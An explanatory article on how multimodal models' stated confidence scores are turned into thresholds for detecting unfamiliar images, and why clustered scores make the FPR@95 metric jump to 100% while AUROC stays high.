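# Clustered verbal confidence scores in multimodal models and the failure of detection thresholds

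## How a model's stated confidence becomes a detection score

A multimodal model is a language model that takes text and images, and sometimes audio or video, and answers in text. When asked what a photograph shows, it will usually name something, even if the photograph shows nothing the developer planned for. Developers therefore often ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, typically as a number from 0 to 100. Researchers call this verbal confidence. A program can compare the number with a threshold and act on the result.

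A developer can use a threshold on the model's stated confidence to flag kinds of images the system wasn't meant to handle, withhold answers that are probably wrong, or send doubtful cases to a person while the rest go through automatically.

### From image to decision

In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) built a pipeline of this kind to test whether multimodal models detect unfamiliar images. In one of their two benchmarks, the prompt lists 200 class names, from goldfish to acorn, plus the option "none of these classes". An image that belongs to one of the 200 classes is in-distribution, and any other image is out-of-distribution. Kim and colleagues define these terms by the list in the prompt because the usual definition, based on a model's training data, fits poorly when those data cover so much of the internet.

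The prompt asks for a prediction and for a confidence score between 0.00 and 100.00 for each of the 201 options. The predicted option must have the highest score, and at least one score must be above zero. The scores need not add up to 100, because the models gave more sensible scores without that constraint.

Shown a photograph of a bald eagle, with a version of the prompt that also asked for reasons, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 98.75 to bald eagle, 1.0 to vulture and 0.25 to "none of these classes". The reply is text, so a program has to find the class names, read the number after each, and reduce the numbers to one detection score for the image. Kim and colleagues pass the numbers through a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. The detection score is the largest of these values among the 200 listed classes. If it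 exceeds the threshold, the program treats the image as familiar.

The softmax is very steep on a 0–100 scale. A class with 90 against a single rival with 80 ends up with more than 99.99% of the total. If the softmax is applied directly to the numbers the model wrote, the eagle's lead of almost 98 points gives a score that a computer stores as exactly 1. GPT-4o also gave 94.72 to lorikeet and 8.65 to toucan for a bird that the benchmark counts as unfamiliar, which gives a score of exactly 1 too. No threshold can then separate the two photographs, although a threshold of 95 on the written numbers would have.

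Some replies never become a score at all. Kim and colleagues sorted the failures into six kinds:

- the predicted class was not the one with the highest confidence;
- some classes had no number;
- the reply ignored the required format;
- the model declined to identify the image;
- the model named a class that was not on the list;
- the same class appeared twice.

Missing numbers were filled in with zeros, and other faulty replies were left out of the results. GPT-4o gave a usable reply to 85% of 23,031 images, and in most of the failures it said it could not identify the picture. With InternVL2-76B, an open-weight model, adding written guidelines and two sample replies to the prompt cut the failures from 1,280 to 147 on a set of 4,170 images. One sample was not enough, since models tended to copy it whatever the image showed. Because unreadable replies are excluded, published error rates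 of this sort describe only the replies that a program could read, and a working system needs another rule for the rest.

Many pipelines ask the model for a single confidence number. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which used text-only questions, asked for a number from 0 to 100 indicating how likely the answer is to be true. A sample reply to a short arithmetic problem reads "3, 85%". Other designs ask for two numbers. *VL-Calibration* (2026) has the model rate its reading of the image and its reasoning separately, rescales both ratings to 0–1, and takes their harmonic mean, so 0.9 for the image and 0.6 for the reasoning give 0.72. The prompt in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) also asks for separate ratings of these two things, but allows only whole numbers from 0 to 10, inside tags that a program can find. That leaves eleven possible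 values for each rating, and models tend to use just a few round numbers on any scale.

### Written confidence and token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. These probabilities exist whether or not anyone asks about confidence, and they can take a practically continuous range of values. Verbal confidence is part of the text the model writes. When a model writes "90", the tokens in "90" have their own probabilities, and "95" may have been almost as probable, but a reader can't tell this from the reply alone.

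Token probabilities and stated confidence measure different things. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so the token probabilities can be high although the claim is false. A question about confidence at least refers to the claim. The difference should be smaller when the whole answer is one class name or option letter, because the probability of that token is then close to a probability for the answer.

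Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities directly, but many recent closed models return only text through the company's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's SDK, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini had to stop requesting them and asked for another way to score confidence. A reply said they had been unavailable since o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

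Some closed models do return token probabilities, but only in certain versions or settings. The forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports getting them with the reasoning effort set to "none", then losing them after switching on Structured Outputs, the feature that holds a reply to a fixed format. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort settings from "low" to "max" but no "none", so if the older restriction still applies, that model won't return token probabilities. According to *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, and interfaces change, but a developer who starts with a closed model today should probably expect to work with the confidence number the model writes in its reply.

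### Ten images, scored

The standard measures of a detector predate verbal confidence. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) trained image classifiers with an extra output for confidence, between 0 and 1, and flagged an image as unfamiliar when its confidence was at or below a threshold. The same rule works on a number that a program extracts from text.

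Suppose a model receives a list of bird names and ten photographs. For each photograph, it has to pick a name from the list and state its confidence. Only six of the photographs show birds on the list, so any name the model picks for the other four is wrong.

| Photograph | Familiar? | Answer correct? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 98 |
| B | yes | yes | 95 |
| C | yes | yes | 90 |
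| D | yes | no | 85 |
| E | no | no | 80 |
| F | yes | yes | 80 |
| G | no | no | 60 |
| H | yes | yes | 55 |
| I | no | no | 40 |
| J | no | no | 20 |

In out-of-distribution detection, familiar images are the positives, even though the goal is to catch unfamiliar ones. The detector accepts an image as familiar when its score passes the threshold. The **true positive rate** is the share of familiar images it accepts, and the **false positive rate** is the share of unfamiliar images it accepts.

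If the detector accepts scores of 80 and above, it accepts five of the six familiar photographs and one of the four unfamiliar ones, E. The true positive rate is 83% and the false positive rate is 25%. At a threshold of 85, the detector rejects all four unfamiliar photographs but also rejects F and H, so the true positive rate falls to 67%. The **receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve** plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, from one that accepts nothing to one that accepts everything.

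**FPR@95** is the false positive rate at the strictest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the positives. Five out of six is only 83%, so the threshold has to drop to 55 to accept H. That threshold also accepts two of the four negatives, E and G, so FPR@95 is 50%. The measure is sensitive to a single hard photograph like H even when scores are well spread, and it can jump to 100% when most images share a few values.

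**AUROC**, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph. The familiar one scores higher in 21 pairs and ties in one (F and E, both at 80), so the AUROC is 21.5/24, or about 0.90.

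For failure prediction, where the aim is to catch wrong answers, the correct answers are the positives. D becomes a negative because the model misnamed a bird that was on the list, which leaves five positives and five negatives. The same scores work less well for this task. The AUROC falls to 20.5/25, or 0.82, and FPR@95 rises to 60%, because D, E and G all score above H.

**Calibration error** measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Among answers with a stated confidence of 80, about 80% should be correct. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. With bins 20 points wide, the top bin holds A to D. Their average confidence is 92 and three of the four are correct, so the gap is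 17 points. The other bins, from highest to lowest confidence, have gaps of 30, 7.5, 40 and 20 points, and the weighted average is 20.3 points, or 0.203. Kim and colleagues compute calibration error only on familiar images, which would make it 0.222 here.

None of these measures gives a threshold for a working system. DeVries and Taylor chose theirs by minimising detection error, the average of the share of familiar images rejected and the share of unfamiliar images accepted. In the table, the best threshold by this measure is 85, with an error of about 17%. This method needs a sample of unfamiliar images, which a developer may not have. DeVries and Taylor found that familiar images the classifier had got wrong could be used instead, with a modest increase in detection error (from 9.1% to 10.8% for one network). They were working with continuous scores, and they warned that small changes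 in the threshold can make a large difference to the quality of the detector.

### Calibration and discrimination

AUROC and FPR@95 both measure discrimination, which is how well the score ranks positives above negatives. A model can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible.

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always states a confidence of 90 has a calibration error of zero. But its AUROC for failure prediction is only 0.5, the same as random guessing, because every correct answer ties with every wrong one. If the model instead states 20 whenever it is right and 10 whenever it is wrong, its calibration error is 0.73, but its AUROC is a perfect 1 and any threshold between 10 and 20 catches every mistake.

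Real models come close to stating the same confidence for every answer. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of school mathematics problems and asked it to reason step by step before stating its confidence. It got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error therefore equaled its error rate, 0.064, which is low, but its stated confidence was useless for finding the mistakes. With GPT-3.5 on the same kind of problem, step-by-step reasoning cut the calibration error from 0.66 to 0.10, while the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. The calibration error fell because accuracy rose from 28% to 80%, closer to the high confidence the model was already stating, and not because the model became better at judging its own answers.

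A model can also have low calibration error but fail at detection when its scores are very low. LLaVA-v1.6, a small open-weight model tested by Kim and colleagues, rejected most familiar images as "none of these classes" and classified only 2.45% of them correctly. Its calibration error was only 0.044, presumably because its very low scores for the listed classes matched its very low accuracy. Its AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones was 0.50, no better than chance.

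Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. If answers with a stated confidence of 95 are right 70% of the time, a developer with some labelled examples can read every 95 as 70. Such a conversion doesn't change AUROC or FPR@95 as long as it keeps the scores in order and merges none of them. It also can't separate two images that both received a score of 95, because it converts equal scores to the same value.

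## The experiment that exposed the problem: detecting unfamiliar images

In October 2024, Kim and colleagues released the first version of their benchmark results, in which several open-weight models had no useful threshold for detecting unfamiliar images. Any threshold that kept at least 95% of the familiar images also accepted every unfamiliar one, a false positive rate of 100%. Yet on one dataset, one of these models ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones almost as well as GPT-4o did.

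The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the figures are little help in choosing a model today. The experiment is still worth studying because Kim and colleagues published sample replies alongside the error rates, so part of the failure can be traced to what the models wrote.

### The benchmark

The familiar images come from ImageNet200, a set of photographs in the 200 classes that the prompt lists. The unfamiliar ones come from five other datasets. Two of these, NINCO and SSB-Hard, contain things that resemble the listed classes. For example, NINCO includes the caracal, a wild cat that is not on the list, although leopard, lion and cheetah are. The other three datasets differ more from the listed classes. They contain nature photographs (iNaturalist), surface patterns such as "dotted" and "scaly" (Textures), and a broad mix of objects (OpenImage-O).

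Asking a model for its confidence in each of 201 options takes many tokens. For InternVL2-76B, Kim and colleagues report 5,350 tokens for the prompt and 1,936 for a complete reply. They therefore used a quarter of the full benchmark, which came to 23,031 images, 2,200 of them familiar. SSB-Hard supplies 11,770 of the 20,831 unfamiliar images, so any result pooled over the five datasets mostly reflects how a model handles lookalikes.

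The table gives the main results, with AUROC as a percentage. "Usable replies" is the share of replies that met the format rules, and the other columns cover only those replies.

| Model | Usable replies | Accuracy on familiar images | iNaturalist: FPR@95 / AUROC | All five datasets: FPR@95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 89.8% | 2.06 / 97.58 | 23.50 / 88.50 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.9% | 88.8% | 1.53 / 97.73 | 32.97 / 85.74 |
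| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 86.1% | 9.23 / 94.93 | 49.01 / 73.69 |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 88.3% | 100 / 95.57 | 100 / 74.14 |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.7% | 90.2% | 36.69 / 81.26 | 75.95 / 61.63 |
| GLM-4v | 89.0% | 69.4% | 100 / 83.01 | 100 / 77.86 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 71.6% | 2.5% | 100 / 50.05 | 100 / 50.11 |

On iNaturalist, InternVL2-76B has a slightly higher AUROC than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its false positive rate (FPR@95) is 100%, compared with Claude's 9%. Over all five datasets, InternVL2-76B also separates the groups better than the 26B model in the same family, but has a worse FPR@95.

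A high FPR@95 is not unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 14 ordinary image classifiers on three sets of unfamiliar images and found an average of 66.5%. Those classifiers produce practically continuous scores, so a high rate means that many unfamiliar images score as high as familiar ones. But a rate of exactly 100% on each of five very different datasets suggests a problem with the score itself.

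Between 8% and 20% of the replies from each of the three closed models were unusable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to identify the picture 2,550 times and named a class that was not on the list 1,940 times. The open-weight models varied much more, from under 3% unusable replies for InternVL2-76B to more than 99% for Qwen-VL-Chat, which Kim and colleagues left out of the main comparison.

Leaving out unusable replies could make a model look better than it is if it tends to fail to answer on hard images. To check this, Kim and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, which matches images to captions and writes no text, on only the images that GPT-4o had answered. OpenCLIP's false positive rate fell from 61.4% to 58.5%, so the excluded images were slightly harder, but not by enough to explain GPT-4o's lead. GPT-4o also stayed ahead on the 5,707 images for which every model in the table gave a usable reply.

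### Two ways to reach 100%

InternVL2-76B and LLaVA-v1.6 have the same false positive rate for different reasons.

InternVL2-76B produced almost no detection scores between 0 and 100 (Kim and colleagues report the scores as percentages). Most familiar images got the top score and, on iNaturalist, most unfamiliar images got the bottom one, which is why the AUROC is so high. But some familiar images also got the bottom score. If these make up more than 5% of the familiar images, the threshold has to drop to the lowest score in use, and it then accepts every image. Small changes in the sample can determine whether this happens. On the 5,707 shared images, the model's false positive rate for iNaturalist was only 2.20%.

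LLaVA-v1.6 put nearly all the familiar images at the bottom of the confidence scale, along with the unfamiliar ones. Its false positive rate was 100% at every true positive rate that Kim and colleagues plotted, down to 50%. Lowering the target true positive rate therefore doesn't help, and a finer confidence scale wouldn't either, because the model was rejecting almost everything.

The sample replies suggest why. Shown a junco, a small bird on the list of 200 classes, LLaVA-v1.6 described it as a bird that belonged to none of them and gave that option a confidence score of 100. It recognized a bird but did not connect it with the more specific name. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the model's descriptions stayed at the level of "bird" or "flower".

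GLM-4v is probably closer to InternVL2-76B. Its AUROC is about 83% on each of the three more distant datasets. A two-valued score would give roughly the same result if the model rejected nearly all the unfamiliar images and about a third of the familiar ones.

### The second benchmark

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with CIFAR10, a set of low-resolution pictures in ten broad classes such as airplane, bird and cat. The unfamiliar images came from six other datasets, including sets of handwritten digits and house numbers, and there were 40,568 images in all. GPT-4o was the only closed model they included.

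| Model | Usable replies | Accuracy on familiar images | FPR@95, all unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 95.4% | 2.61 | 98.26 |
| InternVL2-26B | 99.8% | 96.2% | 4.77 | 96.66 |
| InternVL2-76B | 99.95% | 90.9% | 100 | 94.29 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 92.5% | 83.5% | 100 | 93.66 |
| GLM-4v | 98.8% | 36.0% | 100 | 67.79 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 72.8% | 16.1% | 92.01 | 31.01 |

(The figure for GLM-4v's usable replies follows from the published count of 40,098. Kim and colleagues print 73.81% beside it, which doesn't match.)

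The same three models again have a false positive rate (FPR@95) of 100%, but LLaVA-v1.6's scores are now informative, whereas before they were useless. "Bird" is now on the list, so the broad descriptions that failed before are good enough. The model names 83.5% of the familiar images correctly and its AUROC is 93.66%, yet its FPR@95 has not improved.

The false positive rate can change abruptly. The two larger InternVL2 models differ by 2.4 points in AUROC but by 95 points in false positive rate. The 26B model names more than 95% of the familiar images correctly, so enough of them probably get the top score to meet the target. The 76B model names 91% correctly and apparently falls short of the target.

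Qwen-VL-Chat has the oddest results. Its AUROC of 31% means that it usually ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones, so a developer would get better detection by reversing its scores. Yet its FPR@95 is still better than InternVL2-76B's.

These results depend on the list as well as on the model. In a separate test on ImageNet200 with InternVL2-26B, Kim and colleagues moved the group of classes containing the right answer to the start of the list, and both accuracy and AUROC rose. Moving that group to the end or shuffling the list lowered both. A working detector can't use this method, which requires knowing the right answer in advance, but a developer who reorders or extends the list should expect the scores to change.

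### What the softmax adds

Kim and colleagues found that most detection scores were either 0 or 100, and concluded that the models typically gave 100 to one class and 0 to all the others. That doesn't follow from the scores alone, because the pipeline first passes the models' written numbers through a softmax, which on a 0–100 scale pushes even graded answers to the extremes.

In one example, GPT-4o was shown a photograph of a centipede, one of the listed classes, but described it as more like a millipede. It gave 80 to "none of these classes", 45 to snail and 40 to centipede, which is a sensible way to express doubt. A softmax turns the 80 into practically 1, the 45 into 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the 40 into 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The image therefore gets a detection score of practically 0, even though GPT-4o gave one of the listed classes a 45.

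The softmax may not have acted on the numbers as written. Kim and colleagues' formula first divides them by a temperature, a constant that softens the result when it is large. They don't state its value, and in their conference slides they say only that the softmax applies to all the confidence values.

If the program had rescaled the numbers to 0–1 before the softmax and used no further temperature, a reply with full confidence in one class and none in the other 200 would score *e*/(*e* + 200), or about 1.3%, so no image could have reached the published 100.00. A temperature high enough to keep the centipede's 45 in the middle of the scale would also rule out a score of 100.00. So if the plotted scores come after the softmax, it probably acted on the raw numbers or something close to them. Kim and colleagues have put the prompts and replies online, so anyone can recalculate the scores without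 the softmax.

Kim and colleagues print four sample replies each from GPT-4o and InternVL2-26B. The last column below shows rounded values, assuming a softmax on the raw numbers.

| Model | Photograph | On the list? | Highest number for a listed class | Number for "none of these classes" | Score after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | bald eagle | yes | 98.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | centipede | yes | 45 | 80 | 0 |
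| GPT-4o | bird resembling a lorikeet | no | 94.72 | 0.13 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | purple flowers | no | 0 | 99.99 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | tree frog | yes | 99.99 | 0 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | bucket | yes | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | spider | no | 99.99 | 0 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | caracal | no | 0 | 99 | 0 |

GPT-4o's four replies have four different top numbers for the listed classes, but the softmax reduces them to two scores. InternVL2-26B's replies have only two different top numbers even before the softmax. The tree frog and the spider both get 99.99, and the bucket and the caracal both get 0, so removing the softmax would not separate either pair.

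In principle, the softmax can break a tie. A 99 for "none of these classes" leaves the listed classes a slightly larger share than a 100 does, so the caracal should score slightly above the bucket. But the difference is smaller than 10⁻⁴³, and any ordinary rounding would remove it. This order is also wrong, since the bucket is the familiar image.

Eight replies are weak evidence, and Kim and colleagues chose these to illustrate right and wrong decisions. The replies came from the version of the prompt that also asks for reasons, and none came from InternVL2-76B or GLM-4v, two of the models with a false positive rate of 100%.

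The error rates are a second check. On a smaller sample of 4,170 images, InternVL2-26B put 26.88% of the unfamiliar images in "none of these classes" and the other 73.12% in a listed class. Its false positive rate was also 73.12%, at true positive rates of both 95% (FPR@95) and 90%. For this model, the threshold only reproduced the choice of class, and the confidence scores added no information. GPT-4o put 16.08% of the unfamiliar images in a listed class, and its false positive rate was 15.62% at one of these true positive rates and 19.34% at the other, so its scores did add a little information.

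Kim and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the detection score, using InternVL2-26B with Reflexive Guidance, their prompting remedy. The false positive rates were similar, from 10.3% to 11.6%, which they attribute to the models' tendency to give high confidence to a single class. But all three formulas start with the softmax, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

The softmax could account for much of the clustering in GPT-4o's scores. The sample replies from InternVL2-26B and LLaVA-v1.6 were already extreme, so the softmax probably changed little for those models. InternVL2-76B most likely resembles InternVL2-26B, but only its raw replies can confirm that. A developer building a similar detector can avoid this uncertainty by applying the threshold to the number the model writes, or by choosing a softmax temperature that keeps a 45 distinct from a 0.

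### Overconfidence and clustering

Earlier in 2024, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro had reported in *Overconfidence Is Key* that both language models and vision-language models tend to overstate their confidence. They asked the models for a single confidence score for the predicted answer and did not study the detection of unfamiliar images.

Kim and colleagues interpret their result similarly, as a sign that open-weight models need better calibration. Overconfidence is certainly present. InternVL2-76B and GPT-4o are about equally accurate on familiar images, but InternVL2-76B is worse at giving its wrong answers lower confidence. One measure of this, the average error rate as a program accepts answers from most to least confident, is 0.075 for InternVL2-76B and 0.019 for GPT-4o.

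But a model that never states a confidence below 90 can still rank its answers well, so overconfidence alone doesn't produce a false positive rate of 100%. Low calibration error doesn't prevent one, either. On CIFAR10, GLM-4v had the lowest calibration error of any model tested, 0.006, but its accuracy was 36% and its false positive rate was 100%.

### Later tests

The closest later studies differ from this experiment in ways that make it hard to tell whether newer models would fail the same way.

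*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on about 40,000 pairs of an image and an object category. Lin, Bai and colleagues argue that a list of classes poorly defines what is unfamiliar to a model trained on so much of the world's imagery. In their benchmark, an object counts as out-of-distribution if it is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form, even when its category is common. The models did markedly worse on such objects. Because the questions call for a yes or a no, the benchmark measures mistakes on unfamiliar input, not whether a model's stated confidence can flag that input.

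*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability in open and closed multimodal models. It uses question-answering benchmarks such as ScienceQA and MMMU-Pro, and its measures include calibration error and AUROC. It tests failure prediction rather than the detection of unfamiliar images. The InternVL2-76B results show that a good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold.

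*Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports FPR@95 for detecting unfamiliar images with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. In one comparison, the rate stayed below 2% in all five settings. But the method supplies extra labels for things that might appear outside the list, so its low rates don't show how a plain request for a confidence number would perform. The two models are also from roughly the same generation as those Kim and colleagues tested.

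The 100% figures are therefore evidence about a particular set of older models sorting everyday photographs into a fixed list of categories. Detecting industrial defects, AI-generated pictures or harmful images is a different task, and a developer would need to check a detector's scores on that task before relying on any threshold.

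## Why a few distinct values break the false positive rate

A threshold can only separate images that have different scores. If a model gives only two scores, one high and one low, the only useful threshold lies between them. A threshold above the high score rejects every image, and one at or below the low score accepts every image. Simple arithmetic on this case explains the 100% figures that Kim and colleagues reported and shows how good some of those detectors were.

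### The two-value case

Let *t* be the share of positives that get the high score, and *f* the share of negatives that do. The ROC curve then has one usable point, with a false positive rate of *f* and a true positive rate of *t*. Its other two points are the ends of the curve, where the detector accepts nothing or everything.

To find the AUROC, pick a positive and a negative at random. The positive scores higher if it has the high score and the negative has the low one, which happens with probability *t*(1 − *f*). The two tie if both are high or both are low, with probability *tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*). Counting ties as half gives

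AUROC = *t*(1 − *f*) + ½[*tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)] = (1 + *t* − *f*)/2

*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) derives the same result for medical tests, where it equals the average of sensitivity (*t*) and specificity (1 − *f*).

By contrast, FPR@95 equals *f* if *t* is at least 0.95, because the usable point then meets the target. If *t* is any lower, the only threshold that accepts at least 95% of the positives is the one that accepts everything, so FPR@95 is 100%.

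Suppose a detector gives the high score to 930 of 1,000 familiar photographs and 20 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Then *t* is 0.93, *f* is 0.02 and the AUROC is 0.955, which most people would call very good. But the detector is 20 familiar photographs short of the 95% target. To accept them, the threshold has to drop to the low score, which lets in all the remaining photographs, including 980 unfamiliar ones, so FPR@95 is 100%.

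If a developer is willing to accept 93% of familiar images instead of 95%, the detector lets in only 2% of unfamiliar ones. FPR@95 doesn't capture this. The metric is accurate, because this detector can't accept 95% of familiar images without accepting everything, but it describes performance only at that 95% requirement, and its value can depend on a handful of images.

At the extreme, a model gives every image the same score. The ROC curve then has no usable point, the AUROC is 50%, and the false positive rate is 100% for any target above zero. GPT-4 stated 100% confidence for every mathematics problem, and LLaVA-v1.6 came close to this extreme on ImageNet200, with an AUROC of 50.11%. FPR@95 is the same for a single-score detector as for the one in the example, although the first is useless and the second nearly meets the target.

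### Working backwards from the published figures

Kim and colleagues did not publish *t*, but it can be worked out. The formula rearranges to *t* = 2 × AUROC − 1 + *f*, and when FPR@95 is below 100% in the two-value case, it equals *f*. (The page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.roc auc score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives 2 × AUROC − 1 its own name, the Gini coefficient. In the two-value case it is simply *t* − *f*.)

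The table below checks this calculation by comparing the same familiar images with a different set of unfamiliar ones in each row. If a model uses only two scores, *t* must be the same in every row. Kim and colleagues published the FPR@95 and AUROC figures, shown as percentages, and *t* is calculated from them. The figures for InternVL2-76B come from the smaller sample of 4,170 images, and the others from the full run of 23,031.

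| Unfamiliar images | InternVL2-76B: FPR@95 / AUROC | *t* | InternVL2-26B: FPR@95 / AUROC | *t* | GPT-4o: FPR@95 / AUROC | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 51.28 / 71.89 | 95.06 | 82.59 / 58.32 | 99.23 | 22.30 / 92.08 | 106.46 |
| SSB-Hard | 71.02 / 62.02 | 95.06 | 94.21 / 52.51 | 99.23 | 38.95 / 81.41 | 101.77 |
| iNaturalist | 2.20 / 96.43 | 95.06 | 36.69 / 81.26 | 99.21 | 2.06 / 97.58 | 97.22 |
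| Textures | 10.76 / 92.15 | 95.06 | 28.08 / 85.56 | 99.20 | 7.45 / 95.85 | 99.15 |
| OpenImage-O | 14.27 / 90.40 | 95.07 | 50.89 / 74.16 | 99.21 | 3.78 / 97.17 | 98.12 |

For the two InternVL2 models, *t* is the same in every row to within rounding, so they effectively used two scores. For GPT-4o, *t* varies and twice exceeds 100%, which is impossible for a share. GPT-4o therefore gave enough intermediate scores to affect the calculation, although most of its scores were also 0 or 100.

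On the smaller sample, InternVL2-76B named a listed class for 1,632 of 3,671 unfamiliar images, or 44.46%. Its FPR@95 over all the unfamiliar images was also 44.46%, so the threshold added nothing to the model's choice of class. The same was true of InternVL2-26B.

InternVL2-76B only just met the 95% target on this sample. It gave usable replies to 385 familiar images, and a *t* of 95.06% means that 366 of them got the high score, the smallest number that reaches 95%. If only 365 had, all five of its false positive rates would have been 100%.

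On the full run, *t* was below 95%. The AUROC for iNaturalist was 95.57%, so *t* − *f* was 91.14% and *f* was at most about 3.9%. Although its published false positive rate was 100%, the detector could therefore accept at least 91% of the familiar images while accepting fewer than 4% of the iNaturalist ones. On the 5,707 images that every model answered, *t* was 96.4%, and the published rate was again 2.20%.

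The model hardly differed between these samples. If its true share were exactly 95%, the share in a sample of 385 images would typically be about one percentage point higher or lower, and FPR@95 would be 2% or 100% more or less by chance.

### A reversed ranking

On the full run, InternVL2-26B beats InternVL2-76B on FPR@95 for iNaturalist, 36.69% to 100%, although its AUROC is much lower, 81.26% against 95.57%.

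The smaller model gave the high score to 99.2% of the familiar images, easily meeting the 95% target, but also to more than a third of the iNaturalist images. The larger model rejects nearly all the iNaturalist images, but also between 5% and 9% of the familiar ones. If the target were 90%, the smaller model's false positive rate would still be 36.69%, while the larger model's would be below 4%.

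CIFAR10 shows the same thing with two detectors that are almost equally good. InternVL2-26B has a *t* of 98.1% and a false positive rate of 4.77% over all the unfamiliar images. InternVL2-76B has a published rate of 100%, but its AUROC figures imply that *t* is between 93.3% and 95% and *f* is between 4.7% and 6.4%. The published rates differ by about 95 points, although the real difference in the share of unfamiliar images accepted is less than two points.

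### More than two values

A few extra values don't necessarily help. As Muschelli notes, a score with a fixed number of categories has one fewer threshold than it has categories. Suppose a model only ever states 98, 95, 90 or 85:

| Stated confidence | Share of positives | Share of negatives | True positive rate at this threshold | False positive rate at this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 20% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
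| 95 | 55% | 10% | 75% | 12% |
| 90 | 15% | 18% | 90% | 30% |
| 85 | 10% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The AUROC is 0.863, but FPR@95 is 100% because no threshold gives a true positive rate between 90% and 100%. More than 5% of the positives have a score of 85, the lowest value in use, so any threshold low enough to reach a 95% true positive rate also accepts every negative, even though 85 sounds like high confidence.

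The number of distinct values therefore does not determine FPR@95 on its own. Even with a hundred possible values, a score has an FPR@95 of 100% if 6% of the positives share the lowest one, while a score with only two can do well if almost all the positives get the higher one.

### How software treats ties

The detector with a *t* of 0.93 and an *f* of 0.02 has an FPR@95 of 100% under only one convention. Other conventions that seem reasonable give very different figures for the same scores.

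| Rule | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use a real threshold that accepts at least 95% of positives | 100% |
| Break ties at random until 95% of positives are accepted | 30% |
| Use the real threshold whose true positive rate is nearest to 95% | 2% |
| Treat the unfamiliar images as the positives | 7% |

Random tie-breaking gives a false positive rate of 30%. To reach 95% of familiar images, the detector must accept 2 of the 7 percentage points that have the low score. It does this by accepting two sevenths of all low-scoring images, which adds 28 points to the 2% of unfamiliar images already accepted. Linear interpolation between the points of the ROC curve at 95% gives the same answer. A real system could accept low-scoring images at random, but few developers would want to accept another 28% of the unfamiliar images to gain 2% of the familiar ones.

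The last row reverses the roles of the familiar and unfamiliar images. The detector gives the low score to 98% of the unfamiliar images, which meets a 95% target, and wrongly flags 7% of the familiar ones. Reversing the roles does not change AUROC.

The package described in PyPI's *Calculate common OOD detection metrics* uses the first rule, returning the false positive rate when the true positive rate is "at least 95%". Kim and colleagues must have used it too, since the second and third rules would have given InternVL2-76B a false positive rate below 100%.

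In custom code, the false positive rate can also depend on the order of the images in the file. If a program sorts the images by score and works down the list one at a time, tied images stay in their file order. The false positive rate in the example is then 2% if the familiar images come first and 100% if the unfamiliar ones do. Scikit-learn avoids this by placing thresholds only at distinct score values, as shown by a copy of its code in CausalML's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*.

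AUROC also depends on how ties are counted, though there is more agreement about how to count them. The textbook chapter *Chapter 5 Empirical AUC* explains that joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines gives the same area as counting ties as half. Joining them with steps gives ties no credit. In Muschelli's example, a test with a sensitivity of 50/85 and a specificity of 52/84 has an AUROC of 0.604 with straight lines and 0.364 with steps.

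Muschelli prefers steps, because a straight line suggests that a two-valued test can reach combinations of sensitivity and specificity that it can't. That is a fair objection to how the curve is drawn, but the stepwise area is a flawed summary of ranking because it gives different AUROCs to scores that contain no information: 0 for a constant score, 0.25 for a coin toss, and 0.5 for random numbers with many decimal places. Counting ties as half gives all three 0.5.

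### Why recalibration leaves the problem in place

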